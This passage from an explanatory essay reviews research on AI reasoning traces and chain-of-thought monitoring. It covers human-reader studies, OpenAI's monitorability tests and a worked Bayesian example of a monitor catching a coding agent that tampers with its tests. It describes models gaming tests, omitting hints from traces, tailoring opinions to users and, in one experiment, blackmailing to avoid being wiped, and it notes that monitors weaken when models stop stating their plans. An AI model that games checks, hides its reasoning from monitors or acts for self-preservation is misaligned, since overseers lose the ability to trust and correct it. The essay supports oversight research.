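In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group. The group that saw arguments for and against also scored 60.4%. These results don't support the study's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people more likely to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Kambhampati and colleagues repeat that conclusion in their position paper. It fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw that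 accepted more answers of both kinds, though only 4 points more of the wrong ones.

None of these differences is very certain, because each percentage rests on about 100 judgements and two groups could easily differ by 10 points by chance. The increases in accepted right answers for the full trace and the one-sided argument are barely large enough to distinguish from chance, and the advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers is not large enough.

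The study still gives reason for caution, because people who read the full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Whether they found the trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. In 56.5% of cases, they found that it helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and they accepted 87% of those answers. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36%. The published figures imply that about 45% of answers were wrong after a helpful trace and 56% after an unhelpful one. An unhelpful trace was therefore only weak evidence of a wrong answer, and readers gave it too much weight.

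The researchers made half the answers wrong on purpose. When a model is right 95% of the time, a person who accepts every answer will do well, and a trace can help much less.

### Good for training, hard to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the traces that help a model with the ones that people can follow. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on CoTemp, a set of questions about events that overlap in time. In each training example, one of four kinds of text preceded the correct answer: a trace by DeepSeek-R1, a summary of that trace, an explanation based on it, or a short, correct trace that a program built from the relevant facts.

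R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while the program's correct traces were among the least useful. The researchers then showed each kind of text to 25 people, 100 in all, who rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
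| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It fits the facts in the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The order is almost the reverse of the order for training. R1's traces scored significantly worse than the correct ones on every quality compared. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance, and should write separate explanations for people.

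Length may explain much of the result. A CoTemp question takes one or two facts to answer, so readers will understandably be annoyed if they have to work through R1's false starts to find them. On a problem that takes twenty steps, a two-line explanation might get a lower rating. The study also measured only people's opinions of the text, yet it labelled the two middle rows of the table "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that human opinions can't measure faithfulness.

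Palod's results show why readers' opinions of a text are a poor substitute for testing what they learn from it. DeepSeek V3 wrote one-sided arguments defending R1's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants found these arguments helpful 83% of the time, far more often than the full trace, but judged answers no more accurately with them.

People also have trouble telling which steps in a trace influence others. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants which earlier step had influenced a later one. The researchers had determined the correct option by changing earlier steps and measuring the effect on later ones. Participants chose it 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was correct only 42% of the time.

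Errors in the answer key may explain part of the low score, because tests of this kind can miss a step's influence when the model has another route to the same result, as with the calculation that gave 408 twice. But a score so close to chance still suggests that a trace can be easy to follow and yet give people little idea of which sentences mattered.

### Language models as readers

Companies can't have people read millions of traces, so the monitor is usually another language model. It only has to detect something specific, such as a coding agent cheating on its tests, which is a narrower task than understanding the reasoning.

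Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace might reveal more than an answer when training grades only the answer. Such training shapes the trace indirectly, through the trace's effect on the reward, much as it shapes the model's activations. If the training penalises answers that display an intention to misbehave, that intention may still appear in the trace, where it isn't directly penalised.

OpenAI tested how well this works in a study from December 2025, which its researchers presented at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Monitoring Monitorability*. It has 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three types:

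- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether that change affected the behaviour.
- **Process.** Experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- **Outcome.** The researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict it.

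The study scores a monitor by its sensitivity times its specificity, the measure that Xiong and colleagues later used for their small models. A monitor that flags responses at random with probability r has a sensitivity of r and a specificity of 1 − r, so it scores

r × (1 − r)

which is never more than 0.25. A useful monitor has to beat that. The 0.21 that Xiong's group measured after training on very hard mathematics problems is no better than flipping a coin.

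In almost every setting, a monitor that read only the trace was much better at detecting misbehaviour than one that saw only the actions and final output, even though the actions include the misbehaviour itself. A changed test file, for example, may look like an ordinary correction unless the monitor can read in the trace that the model couldn't pass the original test. Monitors also got better when they reasoned more, and they improved faster if they could read the trace.

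OpenAI found most of the leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Results were weakest on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect that a model is adjusting its judgement to please the user. Gema likewise found that traces did little or nothing to help a judge spot tailored opinions.

Monitors did better when OpenAI set a model to reason for longer, which makes sense because a longer trace has more text in which a clue could appear. Chen's group had found that traces that omitted a hint were longer than those that mentioned it, but the two results are compatible. OpenAI mainly compared models at different effort settings, while Chen's group compared individual traces, and an individual trace may be long just because the model had trouble constructing an argument for the hinted answer.

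Developers can therefore choose between a larger model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models, with up to a 100-fold difference in the computing power used for initial training, and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and monitors could learn more from its trace. OpenAI calls the extra computation, or the small loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". However, it trained each model only once, and one model departed clearly from the trend.

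They also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. The traces from these follow-up questions helped monitors, especially if the original reasoning was short. The model's replies alone helped less. The reasoning before a reply contains more information than the reply, which is useful to know because Hao's experiment with the missing Einstein showed how unreliable such replies can be.

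These tests also have weaknesses. Many of them depend on researchers knowing what really happened, which can be difficult. For example, if a programming task that should be impossible has a clever solution, an honest response will look like cheating. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score, and a better way to filter out questions on which the effect of a hint is mostly noise.

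In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) grade the trace directly, without needing to know how the model reached its answer. They use a language model to score the trace's legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and its coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems, but a trace with full coverage may still have played no part in producing the answer. The researchers recommend using their method alongside tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

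### A statement and a silence

Even with disclosure rates of 25% or 40% in the hint tests, a trace can be useful, depending on whether it mentions the hint. A mention is much stronger evidence that the model used the hint than an omission is that it didn't.

Suppose a coding agent tampers with its tests in 1% of runs. When it tampers, its trace mentions the plan 40% of the time. When it doesn't, a similar passage appears in 0.2% of traces anyway, perhaps because the model considers tampering and decides against it. In 10,000 runs, a reader can expect roughly this:

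| | Tampered | Did not tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions a plan to tamper | 40 | 20 |
| Trace doesn't mention one | 60 | 9,880 |

Of the 60 runs with a stated plan, 40 involve tampering, so the probability has risen from 1% to 67%. Of the 9,940 runs without one, 60 involve tampering, so the probability has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × P(evidence | tampered) / P(evidence | did not tamper)

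The odds of tampering before reading the trace are 1 to 99. A stated plan multiplies those odds by 0.40/0.002, or 200, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.60/0.998, or about 0.6. The monitor misses more than half of the tampering, but its alarms are well worth investigating.

The value of silence depends on how often the model would have mentioned the plan. The next table changes only that rate.

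| Tampering runs that mention the plan | Chance of tampering if mentioned | Chance of tampering if not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 67% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 9% | 0.98% |

If 95% of runs with tampering state the plan in the trace, a trace that states no plan is good evidence that the model did not tamper. It is almost no evidence if the rate is 2%, which is close to what Chen's group saw after rewarding a model for following wrong hints. A stated plan still makes tampering about nine times as likely, but only 2 of the 100 runs with tampering now contain one.

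Repeated runs with no mention of tampering can be weaker evidence of honesty than they appear. After ten such runs, multiplying 0.6 by itself ten times and concluding that the agent is almost certainly honest would be valid only if each trace had its own independent chance of revealing the plan. If training has made the model unlikely to mention such plans at all, all ten traces will omit it for the same reason, and the last nine will add very little evidence.

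The score OpenAI uses doesn't depend on how common the misbehaviour is, so it's good for comparing models but isn't enough to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct. The monitor in the example scores about 0.40. If tampering occurred in 10% of runs instead of 1%, its score would be the same, but 96% of its alarms would be correct instead of 67%.

In November 2026, Pachocki's team at OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. In December, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. If models write down what they are doing less often because of these changes, the lower rows of the last table will apply, and a trace's failure to mention something will lose its value as evidence well before its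 statements do.

### Whether to rely on the text

Kambhampati and colleagues advise people to stop looking for meaning in traces. They argue that anyone who needs to trust a solution should check the solution itself, either personally or with a program made for that type of problem. They would also let developers give up readable traces if doing so improved accuracy, even by replacing words with arbitrary vectors. They don't object to research on how traces help the model itself, and they make an exception for tool calls, which must have a definite meaning because they have effects outside the model.

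Barez and colleagues would still use traces for communication and monitoring, but they want causal checks, such as editing a step, before anyone treats a trace as an explanation.

Korbak and colleagues consider traces an imperfect and fragile source of information that developers should preserve. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly recommends that developers agree on standard evaluations, publish the results for their models, and, all else equal, avoid training traces to "look nice". A reward for nice-looking traces would make a reassuring trace less informative, because it would encourage the model to write one whether or not there was a problem.

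One factual disagreement is whether the words in a trace reliably mean what they appear to mean. Kambhampati's group accepts that some passages can be read as reasoning but says this may be accidental. OpenAI's results count against that, at least for the models it tested, because a monitor that takes the words at face value could hardly do so much better than one that sees only the actions if their apparent meaning were accidental. The evidence from mazes and word problems is about whether the steps are correct, and a trace can reveal a plan to edit a test even when all its arithmetic is wrong. Barez and Korbak disagree mostly about how much of the reasoning appears in the text, and that may change as models learn to solve harder problems without a trace.

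The rest of the disagreement is about how traces are used. Kambhampati's group is concerned with a person deciding whether to believe a single answer, who may accept a wrong one because its trace is plausible. Korbak's group has in mind a monitor that reads thousands of traces, where a false alarm only requires a second look and a single true statement may expose a serious problem. A company could sensibly address both concerns by checking answers directly and monitoring the traces. Direct checks can't entirely replace the monitor, because many kinds of misbehaviour produce outputs that pass them.

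The two positions do conflict over whether to give up readable language. A developer who did so might gain some accuracy, but nobody could read the traces for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitorability tax is the opposite choice, in which a developer accepts more computation or a less capable model to get a more readable trace.

### Judging, debugging, learning and explaining

Someone who wants to know whether an answer is right should test it if possible, for instance by running the code or putting the number back into the equation. When no test is available, reading the trace may help a little, as it seems to have helped Palod's participants. A wrong step should lower a reader's confidence, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong. Half of the correct responses in the sample from Xie's group contained at least one wrong step.

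Reading a trace is more useful when the answer is known to be wrong and the reader wants to find where the model went wrong. It works best on problems the model can't solve without a trace, because the wrong answer then probably depended on the text. A mistake the reader notices may still be harmless, since models often correct a mistake a few lines later or never use the result. To check, the reader can correct the suspect line, delete everything after it, and have the model continue several times. If most of the new answers are right, that line was probably the problem. This test requires the raw trace, because a summary may omit the line or correct it without any sign of the change.

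For a student who wants to learn a method, it doesn't matter whether the model used the trace, as long as the steps are valid. "16 divides both numbers" is a good lesson even if the model had the answer before writing the trace. Trying the method on another problem with a known answer can expose an invalid step, such as cancelling the sixes. Bhambri's ratings suggest that a summary or a written explanation will be easier to study than the raw trace, but those need the same check.

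Traces are hardest to use for inferring why a model did something, because a stated motive can't be checked against what the model does next, as a stated plan can. In the blackmail experiment by Macar's group, the sentences about the model's own survival looked like the motive but had hardly any effect on the outcome. A stated reason is best treated as a guess about the cause, which an experimenter can test by removing the supposed cause from the prompt. In this case, the experimenter would delete the email about the plan to wipe the model and run the scenario many more times. If the blackmail stops, the threat mattered, and if it continues at the same rate, the model didn't need the threat, regardless of what the traces mentioned.
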